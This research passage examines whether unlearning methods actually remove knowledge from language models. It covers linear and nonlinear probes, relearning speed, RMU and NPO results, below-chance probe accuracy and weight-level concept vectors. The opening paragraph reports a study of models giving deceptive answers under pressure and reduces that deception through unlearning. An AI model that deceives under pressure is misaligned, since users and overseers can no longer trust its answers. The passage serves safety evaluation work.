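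Tang and Khanna's method cut the rate of deceptive answers from 50.4% to 2.5% in one model and from 66.6% to 1.0% in the other. Probes trained without labels could still detect the pressure after unlearning, and the change in the model looked like a late-layer shift that counteracts the pressure's effect. If the target of unlearning were a fact, this would suggest that the fact had been suppressed, not removed. But here the model is supposed to keep reading its instructions. When Tang and Khanna instead trained the models to answer as they would in the neutral context, one of them kept only 2 of the 30 secrets its instructions told it to keep, down from 27. A test of the link between the pressure and the answer should therefore probe for the answer the model is about to give, in both the neutral and the pressured context, rather than for the pressure.

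### What a failed probe leaves open

*Compared to What?* shows that a model can keep traces of facts it was trained to unlearn even when a new probe scores no better on it than on a model that never learned them. For each model studied, the researchers built a reference version that had never learned the facts in question. Linear probes recovered no more about those facts from the models unlearned with NPO than from the reference versions. Yet the unlearned models relearned the facts much faster than the reference versions learned them, so something in the weights must have made relearning easier. The unlearned models also gave the correct answers far lower probabilities than the reference versions did, which suggests that they had learned to avoid those answers.

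Relearning speed needs the same kind of control as a probe. Tang and Khanna found that brief retraining brought back most of the deceptive behaviour. When they gave the original models the same training, one model gave in on only 44% of the questions on which it had previously resisted pressure, and the other on 31%. The comparison is suggestive, but a model's behaviour may be harder to change on questions where it resisted from the start.

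The information may also be in a form that the probe cannot detect. RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's internal representations of unwanted text away from their original values, does well in tests with linear probes on hazardous biology and on multiple-choice questions, where the model's accuracy after unlearning is 31.2%, compared with 42.5% for NPO. But Reisizadeh and colleagues found that their answer-writing probes recovered more information from the RMU model than the linear tests had suggested. A multiple-choice score can fall because the model no longer ranks four options correctly, even if its representations still contain enough information to produce a written answer.

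A probe can fail to detect a concept because it reads the wrong token positions. Rupa and Andy developed an unlearning method that trains the model against a probe on the last token of each passage. New probes on the activations averaged over all tokens were still 91% to 96% accurate in the middle layers. Including the average in the training reduced the accuracy of a linear probe on it to about 55%, but the best nonlinear classifier still reached 70% to 79% in those layers.

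Accuracy far below chance is harder to interpret. After this unlearning, a new probe on Pythia-70M's last layer misclassified every held-out passage. Rupa and Andy argue that the information must still be there, because reversing the probe's answers would make it perfect. They recommend reporting the higher of the accuracy and 100% minus the accuracy.

Another explanation is possible. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the representations of the memorised and the control passage in pair $i$, and suppose that unlearning has made the two class averages equal, so that the $n$ differences add up to zero. If the researcher leaves out pair $i$ and trains on the rest, the average difference in the training data is

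$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} d_j = -\frac{d_i}{n-1}$$

A probe that uses this average as its direction points exactly the wrong way for the pair left out, so it always ranks that pair's two passages in the wrong order. An accuracy near zero can therefore result from complete linear erasure on those passages, in which case reversing the probe's answers would not make it accurate on other passages. Testing the probe on passages not used in the unlearning would distinguish the two explanations. Reporting the higher of the accuracies before and after reversal also makes a weak probe look better than it is, as it does in contrast-consistent search. With seven pairs, as here, Rupa and Andy calculate that a probe with no information would average 66%.

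Measuring how far activations have moved cannot replace a probe. *Compared to What?* tested a rule that counts unlearning as successful if activations for the forgotten facts have moved at least 1.5 times as far as those for other facts. A model treated with LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a concept, failed this test. In one case, a model passed even though its lower layers had not changed and still held the facts.

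All these tests depend on what the model computes for particular inputs. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) examine the weights instead in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*. A column of the MLP matrix $W_2$ is the vector that one neuron adds to the residual stream. It has the same number of dimensions as the vectors that the model converts into word scores, so applying that conversion to the column shows which words it promotes. If those words all relate to one subject, such as a particular book, the column is a candidate "concept vector".

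Hong and colleagues located vectors for hundreds of concepts in two open models and used them to build a benchmark called ConceptVectors. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their effect while the model was running. Damaging the vectors directly removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to attempts to extract it.

That combination is the most direct evidence so far that unlearning can leave a concept stored in the weights, because the same vectors survive unlearning and removing them has an effect. The evidence applies only to concepts that show up as recognisable word lists in single vectors, since a concept spread over many columns would not appear in the benchmark.
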